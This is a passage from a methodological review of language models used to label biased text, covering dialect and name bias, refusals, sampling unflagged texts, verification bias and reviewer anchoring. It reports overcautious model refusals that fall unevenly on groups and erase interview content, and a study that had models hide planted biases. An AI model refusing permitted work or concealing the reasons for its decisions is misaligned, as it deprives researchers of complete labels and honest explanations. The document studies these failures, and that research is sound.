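| Asian names | Confident | −0.036 | 18 of 19 |
| Arab names | Hireable | +0.076 | 19 of 19 |
| AAVE | Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| AAVE | Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| AAVE | Hireable | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
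| AAVE | Angry | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| AAVE | Toxic | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

The name gaps are small. A Black name adds about 12 "aggressive" labels per thousand texts, and this gap was statistically significant by itself for only one of the 19 models. Törnberg ran 2,964 tests, one for each combination of model, trait and minority group, and 116 were significant after a correction for the number of tests. The agreement in direction across models is better evidence than the individual results, but the models learned from much of the same web text, so they are not 19 independent tests.

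Some gaps don't fit a stereotype. Eighteen models rated people with Arab names as less angry than people with white names, and 17 rated people with Black names as more nurturing. But for each of the four minority groups, at least 17 models rated its members as less self-disciplined than people with white names.

The dialect gaps are many times larger. Llama 4 Maverick called the tone professional in 94% of its answers about the standard introductions and in none about the AAVE versions, which gave the same information about the writers. It predicted prison in 22% of its answers about the writers of the AAVE versions and never for the writers of the standard ones.

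"Professional tone" is partly about style, and many people would also call an AAVE introduction informal. Törnberg replies that AAVE is a full linguistic system and that a lower rating reflects the low prestige of its speakers. For bias flagging, the smaller gap on "toxic" matters more, because dialect should not affect that rating.

The invented corpus could contain a gap of that size and still have the same overall error rates. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,500 unbiased texts are in AAVE, and that the model wrongly flags 13% of these and about 4% of the other 8,500. That makes 130 false alarms for texts in AAVE and 345 for the others. The total is still 475, or 5% of the unbiased texts, but people who write in AAVE are about three times as likely to have an unbiased text flagged.

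Real corpora may not show a gap of nine points. The toxicity result comes from 20 pairs of messages, all about conflict. Törnberg built the AAVE versions from a list of features, so they may contain more of these features than people normally use in a short message. The cues are also American. The names came from voter records in six Southern states, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would label Nigerian English or a Turkish name in Germany.

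### Why an audit of names can pass

Hireability is the one trait on which names mostly helped minority applicants. All 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, and 12 of these gaps were significant. All 19 also rated people with Black names higher, but by only 0.031 on average. In well-known field experiments, by contrast, employers called back fewer applicants with Black names. When the same models judged introductions in AAVE, hireability ratings fell by 0.305.

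Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to see. Anyone can send a model two CVs that differ only in the name, Emily or Lakisha, and compare the scores, and journalists and researchers have done so for years. Dialect is harder to test because someone first has to write a convincing second version of every text. Training may therefore have overcorrected for names in hiring and left judgements about character and dialect mostly unchanged. An auditor who tested only names and hiring would conclude that the model was fair, or even that it favoured minorities.

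Testing this explanation directly would require comparing the same models before and after the relevant training, which the experiment didn't do. It also doesn't explain the result for Hispanic names, which had no hireability gap on average (−0.001), even though discrimination against Hispanic applicants is a familiar concern too.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found a similar difference between visible and less visible cues in another task. They asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated an identity, such as a Black man who worked as a sales executive. In others the user stated no identity but wrote in AAVE or Singaporean English. The models refused more often when the user stated a Black identity. They almost never refused the dialect prompts, and their answers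 to those prompts were more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion.

A safety test that only used stated identities would have missed the second effect. But the dialect was represented by a single line of instruction beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and a caricature may not have the same effect as a real speaker. The models were also writing answers, not labelling text.

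### Labels that follow the stated source

Telling a model who wrote a post gives it useful context, but it can also move labels that should depend only on the text.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 political and social topics. With no source, agreement was usually above 90%. When the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. The largest drop, 6.18 points, was in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. It rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was a person from China. The model judged the statement by a generalisation about its supposed writer, reasoning that a Chinese person should be expected to support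 the One-China principle.

Party names can sway human coders as well as language models. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) used language models to repeat an experiment in which human coders rated the same Austrian political statements under different party names. In the original study, the coders rated statements on immigration as more positive when they carried the Green party's name and more negative when they carried the name of the far-right FPÖ. The names of the two centre parties made no clear difference. The language models' ratings changed with all four names, and by more than the human coders' ratings did. If a researcher uses such labels to compare how parties talk about immigrants, part of the difference between parties will come from their names.

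Neither experiment had a model judge whether a text was biased, and both used models that are now old. The simplest precaution is to remove the source from the text before labelling, but this also removes the information needed to tell a reclaimed slur from an insult.

### Labels that a model underuses or overuses

Survey researchers call the tendency to give the respectable answer instead of the true one *social desirability*. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested whether models do something similar when they label text, using three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and six sets of tweets. The results for the two harmful labels follow.

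| Label | Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Zephyr rarely called anything offensive, which Kotte calls *leniency*. Mistral and Qwen2.5 labelled more than half of the harmless tweets as hate speech, which Kotte calls *overcorrection*. Training a model to be inoffensive could cause either error. The model may learn to avoid the unpleasant label, or to apply it widely so that its answers don't appear to tolerate abuse. A researcher who switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a study could mistake the change of model for a surge in hate speech.

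The most misleading result came from Zephyr, which labelled 43.0% of the set of 500 tweets as hateful, exactly matching the actual share. It missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the 285 others. Because these errors cancelled out, a researcher who checked only the total would not have noticed them.

With prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of texts that a model flags is

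flagged share = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The reported prevalence equals the true prevalence only when *pm* = (1 − *p*)*f*, meaning that missed texts and false alarms are equal in number. Whether they are equal depends on the corpus. On the invented corpus, where the prevalence is 5%, a model with Zephyr's two error rates would miss 158 biased texts and wrongly flag about 2,270 unbiased ones, giving a reported prevalence of 26%. Even at a prevalence of 43%, the errors cancel only in the total, so comparisons between groups could still be wrong.

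Kotte also found that, in a set of 280 tweets about abortion, all three models put too many in "none", the category for tweets that take no side. 67.5% of the tweets were against abortion, but Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as against, and the other two models labelled 43.9% each.

Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Kotte tried one prompt that described the model as committed to safety and fairness, one that described it as only a labelling function, and one that let it do some reasoning before answering. The safety prompt lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition from 43.9% to 37.1%, and the reasoning prompt raised it to 53.9%. A researcher could have good reasons to pick either of these two prompts, but they gave different estimates of public opinion, both far from 67.5%.

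Social desirability is only one possible explanation. A small model that cannot work out an indirectly expressed opinion would also answer "none". In the Bengali study described earlier, Pramanik and colleagues found that chatbots fell back on default labels even for harmless topics. People had assigned 84 of the comments to topics such as sport, technology or the economy, and on average the chatbots labelled 57% of these "Other". Labels like "sport" are not socially sensitive, so the instructions or difficulty with the text must explain at least some of the chatbots' use of default labels.

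Kotte does not claim to have isolated the cause either. The three models differ in both their original training data and their later training, and the abortion result comes from a single topic on a single platform. Many researchers use far larger models, and Kotte expects those models' errors could be weaker, stronger or of another kind. The percentages in the table therefore shouldn't be applied to a current commercial model, although the arithmetic of cancelling errors holds for a model of any size.

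### What a model remembers about a name

A famous name does more than hint at ethnicity, because a model may also know the person's job, age and country. In a second study, Wang and Song (2026, *When the Text Is Silent*) tested whether this knowledge affects labels that should depend only on the text.

For each of 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, they wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. Some texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for example by making the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others, such as "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", gave no relevant facts. The models had to give the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to answer "cannot determine" otherwise. Each text also appeared with up to four control names, including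 an invented name that matched the celebrity's region and gender.

The three models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and they recognised between 93% and 99% of the celebrities. When the text contradicted a celebrity's real details, no model answered with the real ones. When the text didn't give the person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini answered "cannot determine" every time. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer although the text mentioned only walks and vegetables. It never did this with the invented names.

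Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied without evidence, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not expose the problem. The labels were still wrong as descriptions of the text and of the gardener who shares the celebrity's name.

Pressure in the instructions increased the occupation effect. A warning that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place raised it by 8.7 points, and a promised bonus for every specific answer raised it by 12.4 points. A researcher might well add an accuracy warning like this in the hope of getting more careful labels.

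Wang and Song did not test bias labels, but the mechanism could affect them. Suppose a post says "Send him back where he came from" about a named politician and doesn't mention his background. If the model's training data included the fact that his parents were immigrants, the model may label the post as an attack on a nationality. The same sentence about a private citizen whose background wasn't in the training data may get no target label. A count of abuse against each group would then miss more of the abuse aimed at private citizens than at famous people.

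A famous name can also change a model's rating. In Wang and Song's study, when applicants had only a few hobbies listed, a celebrity's name raised the leadership score Gemini gave them by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. The effect on GPT-5.6 Luna was 0.22 points overall, but it was not statistically significant in the part of the sample set aside to confirm the results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Adding that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk supported a business model raised its rating by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with support from "Saeid Kazemi", an unknown name. These names also differ in apparent ethnicity, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fame. Wang and Song avoided this problem by matching their control names to the celebrity's region.

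Wang and Song tried two safeguards, and both reduced the effects on occupation, age and country to zero:

- A reminder in the prompt that the person may share a name with a public figure, and is not that figure. This made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about gender. Its accuracy on texts that indicated gender through pronouns fell from 85.9% to 77.7%.
- Replacing every name with a placeholder. This raised accuracy on gender to 100% in all three models, since only the pronouns were left. But it needs software that finds names reliably, and it removes information that some studies are about.

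The second drawback is serious for bias flagging because some insults only make sense to a reader who knows who the target is. A model that sees a placeholder instead of a name cannot recognise a racist joke about a particular footballer. A researcher has to decide whether the label should describe the words alone or what an informed reader would understand by them, and then write the instructions to match. The test texts were also very short, and longer posts may contain enough evidence to make the problem rare.

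### Refusals as missing answers

Sometimes a model refuses to label a text. Refusals tend to cluster on the most sensitive questions and texts, so the remaining labels underrepresent those cases.

In the name experiment, 16 of Törnberg's 19 models answered at least 98.5% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 69.6%, Qwen2.5-7B 80.0% and GLM-4.5-Air 82.0%. In the dialect experiment, three Gemini models answered between 75% and 80%, though they had answered more than 99% of the questions about names.

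The paper gives two explanations for the low rates in the name experiment. A note beneath its table of models attributes them to safety filters on questions about negative traits, while the text suggests that the three models had trouble with the required answer format. Formatting errors could affect any question, whereas refusals would particularly remove answers about prison and drug use. The format is an unlikely cause for Claude Haiku, because it answered every question in the dialect experiment, which required the same format. Törnberg found no sign that any model refused one dialect more than the other, so the missing answers may not have distorted the gaps.

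In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful or offensive English posts in inoffensive language, a task meant to reduce harm. The models refused about 3% to 32% of the posts, depending on the model and the dataset, and the refused posts were generally more toxic than average. Posts about nationality made up 1.63 times as large a share of the refusals as of the datasets. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender.

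A model that refuses to rewrite a hateful post might still label it, because labelling doesn't require the model to produce a new version of the post. The count also includes partial refusals, in which the model rewrote the post but added a moral lecture. Refusal rates for labelling could therefore be much lower. But if refusals to label followed the same pattern, more labels would be missing for the worst texts, and for some groups more than others.

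Suppose the flagging model refuses to label 100 of the 10,000 texts in the invented corpus, and 60 of these are biased. It misses 132 (30%) of the other 440 biased texts. A researcher who drops the refusals will report a miss rate of 30%, but the pipeline misses 192 of the 500 biased texts, or 38%. Counting each refusal as "not biased" would include those 60 texts in the miss rate. Sending refusals to human reviewers would recover the 60 texts.

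In interview research, a model's refusal can remove part of a person's account of their life. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. They report that the models' safety guardrails erased a substantial part of the men's stories. A study that lost those passages would underestimate the violence the men experienced.

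Like the flagging model, the chatbot under audit can refuse to answer. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused. Many audits discard refusals before scoring, so they would have missed this difference.

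Scoring the refusals did not help. Two of the judge models could tell biased answers from unbiased ones to some degree, and they rated most refusals as unbiased. With the refusals included, one judge's ratio of flagged answers about North Koreans to flagged answers about Americans fell from 2.38 to 2.03, so bias against the group that the chatbot turned away more often appeared smaller. A better judge would not solve this, because it scores one answer at a time, and the unequal treatment only shows when someone compares the groups' refusal rates.

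Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group next to the bias scores. But refusals can be miscounted. In a second set of prompts, 20 of Llama's refusals to prompts about North Koreans contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and a filter that searched for the straight one counted them as ordinary answers. As a result, Llama appeared to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, when the correct figure was 1.76.

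## What is lost when people review only the flagged texts

Most pipelines send people only the texts the model flagged, because reading everything would cost too much. In the invented corpus, reviewers read 825 texts instead of 10,000. If they make no mistakes, they reject the 475 false flags and confirm the other 350 as biased. The published rate is then 3.5%, although 5% of the corpus is biased.

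The figure leaves out the 150 biased texts that the model missed, which are among the 9,175 that nobody read. It still looks trustworthy because a person has checked every text it counts. Reviewers would have confirmed the same 350 texts if the model had missed none or 1,000, so an auditor can't tell from the reviewed texts how many biased texts the model missed.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate screening tests. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal result, so most cancers the test misses never enter the data. This is called *verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983. The error was once common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

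Cronin and Vickers (2008) explain the correction with an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients who have a scan, 100 get an abnormal result. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

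The correction scales each group up to its full size. Two thirds of biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which implies 50 cancers among all 400 patients with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of 57%.

Precision, the share of positive results that are correct, does not need this correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that estimates of it stay unbiased as long as researchers choose whom to check by the test result alone. Reviewers of the invented corpus would correctly measure the model's precision as 42%. They could get it wrong if they checked only some of the flagged texts and chose them for another reason, such as user complaints.

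### Sampling the unflagged texts

An auditor can estimate the misses by having people read some of the texts that the model passed:

1. Draw 500 texts at random from the 9,175 unflagged ones.
2. Shuffle them in with the flagged texts and remove the model's labels, so that reviewers can't tell which are which.
3. Have reviewers label all of them under the same instructions and the same voting rule.
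4. Multiply the share of biased texts in the sample by 9,175.

Suppose reviewers find 8 biased texts among the 500, or 1.6%. That implies about 147 misses in the whole unflagged set. With *c* confirmed flags, *U* unflagged texts, and *k* biased texts in a sample of *n*, the estimate of recall is

recall = *c* / (*c* + *U* × *k*/*n*).

Here it is 350 / (350 + 147), or 70%. The estimated prevalence is 5.0%, which is almost exactly right.

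A different random sample could easily have contained 5 biased texts, or 12. A standard 95% interval for 8 in 500 is about 0.8% to 3.1%, which means 75 to 287 misses and a recall between 55% and 82%. The range is wide, but it rules out the 3.5% prevalence, since even 75 misses would put the rate at 4.2%. If the auditor read 2,000 unflagged texts and found the same share of biased ones, the range for recall would narrow to between 63% and 77%.

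Small errors by the reviewers have a large effect because biased texts are rare among the unflagged ones. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of unbiased texts biased, they will add about 5 false positives to the 8 biased texts they correctly identify, and the estimated number of missed texts will rise from 147 to nearly 240. Rereading these 13 texts would remove most of the false positives, but it would not recover biased texts that the first reader overlooked.

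Flagged and unflagged texts should also get the same check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test will appear better than it is, on both kinds of error, if researchers check positive results with a superior method and negative results with a different one. An auditor would make this mistake by assigning three trained reviewers to each flagged text and one hurried reviewer to each unflagged text.

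### What zero finds allow

Even if the auditor reads 300 unflagged texts and finds no biased ones, the model may have missed many. If 1% of the unflagged texts were biased, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, or 92 missed texts, and with a recall as low as 79%. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* texts contains no biased ones, the rate could be as high as 3/*n*.

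Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a self-administered test for a virus that causes cervical cancer. The study corrected for verification bias and reported a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 100%, because none of the women who tested negative and had the follow-up examination had the disease. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one case of the disease among these women would have lowered the figure to 70%.

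Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, ran this kind of check in a study of hostility towards immigrants in 277,902 German TikTok comments. Llama 3.3 70B picked out 25,974 comments that discussed immigration, and the researchers excluded the other 251,928. GPT-5.2 then labelled 500 of the excluded comments and found none about immigration. By the rule of thumb, up to 0.6% of the excluded comments, or about 1,500, could still be relevant. That is a sizeable number compared with the 5,651 kept comments that GPT-5.2 labelled hostile.

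The check also used one language model to look for another's misses. A comment such as "Put them all on the next plane" doesn't name immigrants, and if both models fail to connect it with immigration, the check will count it as correctly excluded. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that human labels for a sample of excluded comments would strengthen the check.

### Sampling by score

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues measured how much hate on Twitter a review of flagged posts would miss. They drew 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 without using any model's flags, and three people labelled each tweet. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. When the researchers ranked tweets by the score of the best classifier for each language, about half of the hateful ones fell in the top 3.2%,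 so people who reviewed only those tweets would miss the other half.

*HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper on the same day of tweets, estimated that reviewing the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Flagging more tweets would catch more hate but give reviewers far more to read. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision.

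If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a random sample of 500 should contain only one or two hateful tweets, too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers therefore labelled 30,000 random tweets in each language, enough to expect nearly 90 hateful ones. They also drew 15,000 per language with a probability proportional to early likes, replies and shares. They used this second sample to estimate how much hate users see, which can differ from how much people post.

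An auditor with less money can read a larger share of the texts that scored just below the threshold and a smaller share of the rest. Suppose that, in the invented corpus, the 1,175 unflagged texts with the highest scores contain 120 of the 150 misses, and the other 8,000 contain 30. The auditor reads 250 texts from each part and finds 26 biased ones in the first and 1 in the second. Scaling each count up to the size of its part gives an estimate of 122 + 32 = 154 misses. The typical error of this method is about a quarter smaller than that of a simple random sample of 500 texts.

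Pooling the two parts of the sample would overstate the number of misses. The 27 finds in 500 texts would suggest 495 misses, because high-scoring texts make up half of the sample but only 13% of the unflagged set. The low-scoring part also strongly affects the estimate, since its single find stands for 32 texts and a second would have raised the total to 186. Reviewing this part is useful even though it yields few finds, because a model gives its lowest scores to texts in which it detects no sign of bias, so the kinds of bias it misses will often be there.

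### Sampling by target group

To compare groups, the auditor needs a separate sample for each. In the earlier example of groups A and B, each group was the target of 250 biased texts, but the model missed 25 about A and 125 about B. Suppose the auditor reads 250 unflagged texts about each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Biased texts confirmed among the flags | 225 | 125 |
| Unflagged texts | 4,680 | 4,495 |
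| Biased texts found in a sample of 250 | 1 | 7 |
| Estimated misses | 19 | 126 |
| Estimated total of biased texts | 244 | 251 |
| 95% range for recall | 68–99% | 33–67% |

Judging by the confirmed flags alone, group A seemed to face nearly twice as much bias as group B. With the estimated misses added, the two totals are almost equal. The recall ranges are wide but don't overlap, so even this small sample shows that the model is worse at finding bias against group B.

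To draw these samples, the auditor has to sort the unflagged texts by group without knowing which are biased. The auditor can sort many of them using a list of group names, but this will miss texts that refer to a group only by a code word or a neighbourhood. A flagging model is likely to miss those texts too, so they need a sample of their own.

### Why two detectors cannot replace the sample

Some auditors may try to avoid reading the unflagged texts by running a second detector and comparing the two sets of finds. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. If the detectors find *a* and *b* biased texts, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. For example, if two detectors each find 350 of 500 biased texts and their errors are independent, they will have about 245 finds in common, and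 the formula will give a total of 500.

The method fails when both detectors miss the same kinds of text. Suppose 100 of the 500 biased texts use coded language that neither detector recognises. Each detector still finds 350 texts, but all of these come from the other 400, so both find about 306 of the same texts. The formula then estimates that there are 400 biased texts, which leaves out the 100 coded ones, and the auditor will conclude that each detector's recall is 88% when it is really 70%.

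A study of literature screening shows how large this effect can be. Screening is only an analogy for bias flagging, because screeners judge whether an abstract fits a research topic, but in both tasks a rejected text gets no further reading. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig compared nine screenings of the same 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze. The lead reviewer did one, four trained assistants shared another, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini models did the other seven. Full-text reading later confirmed 316 records as eligible, of which each screening had found between 66% and 84%.

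Two GPT-5.4 runs with identical instructions found 261 and 262 eligible records, with 247 in common. Together they missed 40 of the 316 eligible records, but the formula estimates a total of 277, which would mean they had missed almost none. The lead reviewer and the assistants found 262 and 260, with 212 in common, which gives an estimate of 321. Pairing the lead reviewer with GPT-5.4 gives 317, and pairing GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 gives 303. The two runs of one model therefore gave by far the worst estimate of the four pairs, although each run found about as many records as the people did.

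Seven of the eligible records were each found by only one of the nine screenings, always a human one. This suggests that people notice some things that models miss, but the study's design favoured that result. The researchers read the full text of a record only if at least one of four screenings had kept it, and models did only two of those four. A record kept only by one of the other five model runs could therefore never count as a unique find. The lead reviewer, who made six of the seven unique finds, also decided alone which records were eligible.

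The study itself has some verification bias, as Figalová and colleagues point out, because nobody read in full the 209 records that all four screenings excluded. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of them. The researchers reread those 13 abstracts and judged 11 clearly irrelevant, but could not rule out the other two.

### Filters that discard true findings

Some pipelines use a model to check candidate findings before any person reads them. This removes false findings but also loses some true ones, and the designers may accept that loss deliberately.

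*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions about job, loan and university applications without appearing in its stated reasons. One language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might matter, such as religion or fluency in Spanish. The system then writes its own pairs of applications and runs a swap test on each factor. It discards any factor that the model under test cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

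A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, checks whether the stated reasons cite the factor. On 100 examples, it matched the human judgement 84% of the time. It more often detected a citation where people saw none than missed one they saw, and this kind of mistake makes the system discard true findings. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this because they care more that the reported biases are credible than that the list is complete.

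They also planted known biases in 40 tests by instructing a model to favour or disfavour something and hide that it was doing so. The system found 34 of these biases (85%). It missed the other six because the filter wrongly classified related remarks about the applicant's finances as an admission of the bias.

The 85% covers only biases that the researchers thought of and planted. In normal use, the system never tests a factor that the proposing model fails to suggest, and an earlier quality check removed 42% of the suggestions, some perhaps wrongly. The filter also affects some models more than others. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentions an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, and Arcuschin and colleagues report that this can trigger the filter by mistake. A reader who compared the number of hidden biases per model could therefore conclude that Grok is less biased than it is.

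A medical audit shows how much the filter's instructions can matter. For *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues used language models to look for errors in AI-written clinical notes. Two models, with a third to break ties, reviewed 5,898 candidate errors under instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and kept 618. A physician who did not know these decisions then judged a mix of kept and rejected candidates. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 kept candidates, but also judged all nine rejected ones to be genuine errors.

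Those nine came from the rejected candidates that the panel had rated as important, so we can't infer from them what share of all rejections were real errors. Many rejections reflected a strict standard that excluded real but minor errors. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the models a more lenient instruction, it accepted 79.0% of the candidates in a subset, up from 9.3%. Someone who saw only the final list could not have known that the acceptance rate could change this much.

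### How a suggested label changes the reviewer's answer

The 3.5% in the invented corpus depends on reviewers rejecting every false flag. They may not, because reviewers who know the model's answer tend to move towards it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each of 200 New York excerpts, choosing from 20 themes. Some worked unaided, while others received GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or as highlighted options.

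Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers in most comparisons. They did not work any faster, although an extra question about the suggestions' quality may have slowed them down.

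These changes inflate a model's test results. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided majority labels, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had read its suggestions. Some of the increase could come from better labels, since a suggestion can remind an annotator of a theme they overlooked in a list of 20. But a researcher who has only the assisted labels cannot separate such improvements from deference to the model.

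The annotators were online workers without special training, and their task was to identify themes, not bias. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts, or people who know the community, might resist the suggestions more. But both tasks involve judgements on which reasonable people differ, so a plausible suggestion can more easily influence the answer.

People also accept wrong suggestions when a correct answer exists. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in them. Participants corrected 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those they could not recognise without applying the definitions in the instructions. A false bias flag is closer to the second kind, because a reviewer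 has to compare the text with a written policy before rejecting the flag.

Beck and colleagues also required some participants, chosen at random, to correct any figure they rejected. These participants rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptical ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference. The first result suggests that a bias-review form that requires a written reason for rejecting a flag, but not for confirming one, will increase the number of confirmed flags.

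*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech, compared agreement between annotators with and without a model's hints. Annotators who normally saw the hints then labeled 500 new items without them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was almost the same with hints (0.59) as without (0.57). If the hints had strongly anchored annotators' judgments, they should have raised agreement, so this is some evidence against strong anchoring. But the paper does not report how often annotators chose the model's label in each condition, and annotators who had already worked with the hints may have learned to judge as the model did.

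Suppose reviewers of the invented corpus defer to the model on a fifth of its 475 false flags. They then confirm 95 unbiased texts as biased, along with the 350 that are, and the published rate rises from 3.5% to 4.45%. This is closer to the true 5%, but only because the wrongly confirmed texts offset some of the missed ones. The model's precision would appear to be 54% instead of 42%.

If reviewers know that their queue contains only flagged texts, they know the model's label for each one even when it's hidden. Mixing in the 500 unflagged texts from the random sample removes that clue. It also helps avoid underestimating the model's misses, because reviewers who knew that a text was unflagged might be too quick to pass it.

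## How annotators' backgrounds change what they label as biased

Reviewers disagree with one another even when they haven't seen a model's suggestion. Some of this disagreement is random, since a tired reader may label the same text differently a day later, but some comes from the reviewers' beliefs, identity or country. The reference labels therefore depend partly on who the annotators are.

### Beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts

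In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swear words, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Participants then answered questions about their politics and beliefs. The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with a participant's average rating of those five posts, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

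| Participant's score | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Participants' race mattered much less than their racist beliefs. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. Based on squared correlations, racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation between participants in offensiveness ratings and race for about 1%, partly because only 13% of the participants were Black.

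The comparison somewhat overstates the influence of beliefs because the racism questionnaire overlaps with the rating task. The questionnaire measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and someone who denies that racial inequality exists will naturally find less racism in a complaint about white history month. The first study also used only five hand-picked posts. But the pattern held in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post, and annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist.

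Conservative annotators, and those who scored high on racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A pool dominated by such annotators would therefore overlook bias against Black people and wrongly flag posts by Black writers. Sap and colleagues found signs of this in Perspective API, whose scores for anti-Black posts better matched the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs than those of other annotators.

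### Average differences between groups

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) formed three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool labelled each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers chose a third of the comments because they mentioned African Americans and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

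The table gives the odds that raters in the two identity pools applied a label, divided by the odds for the control pool. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
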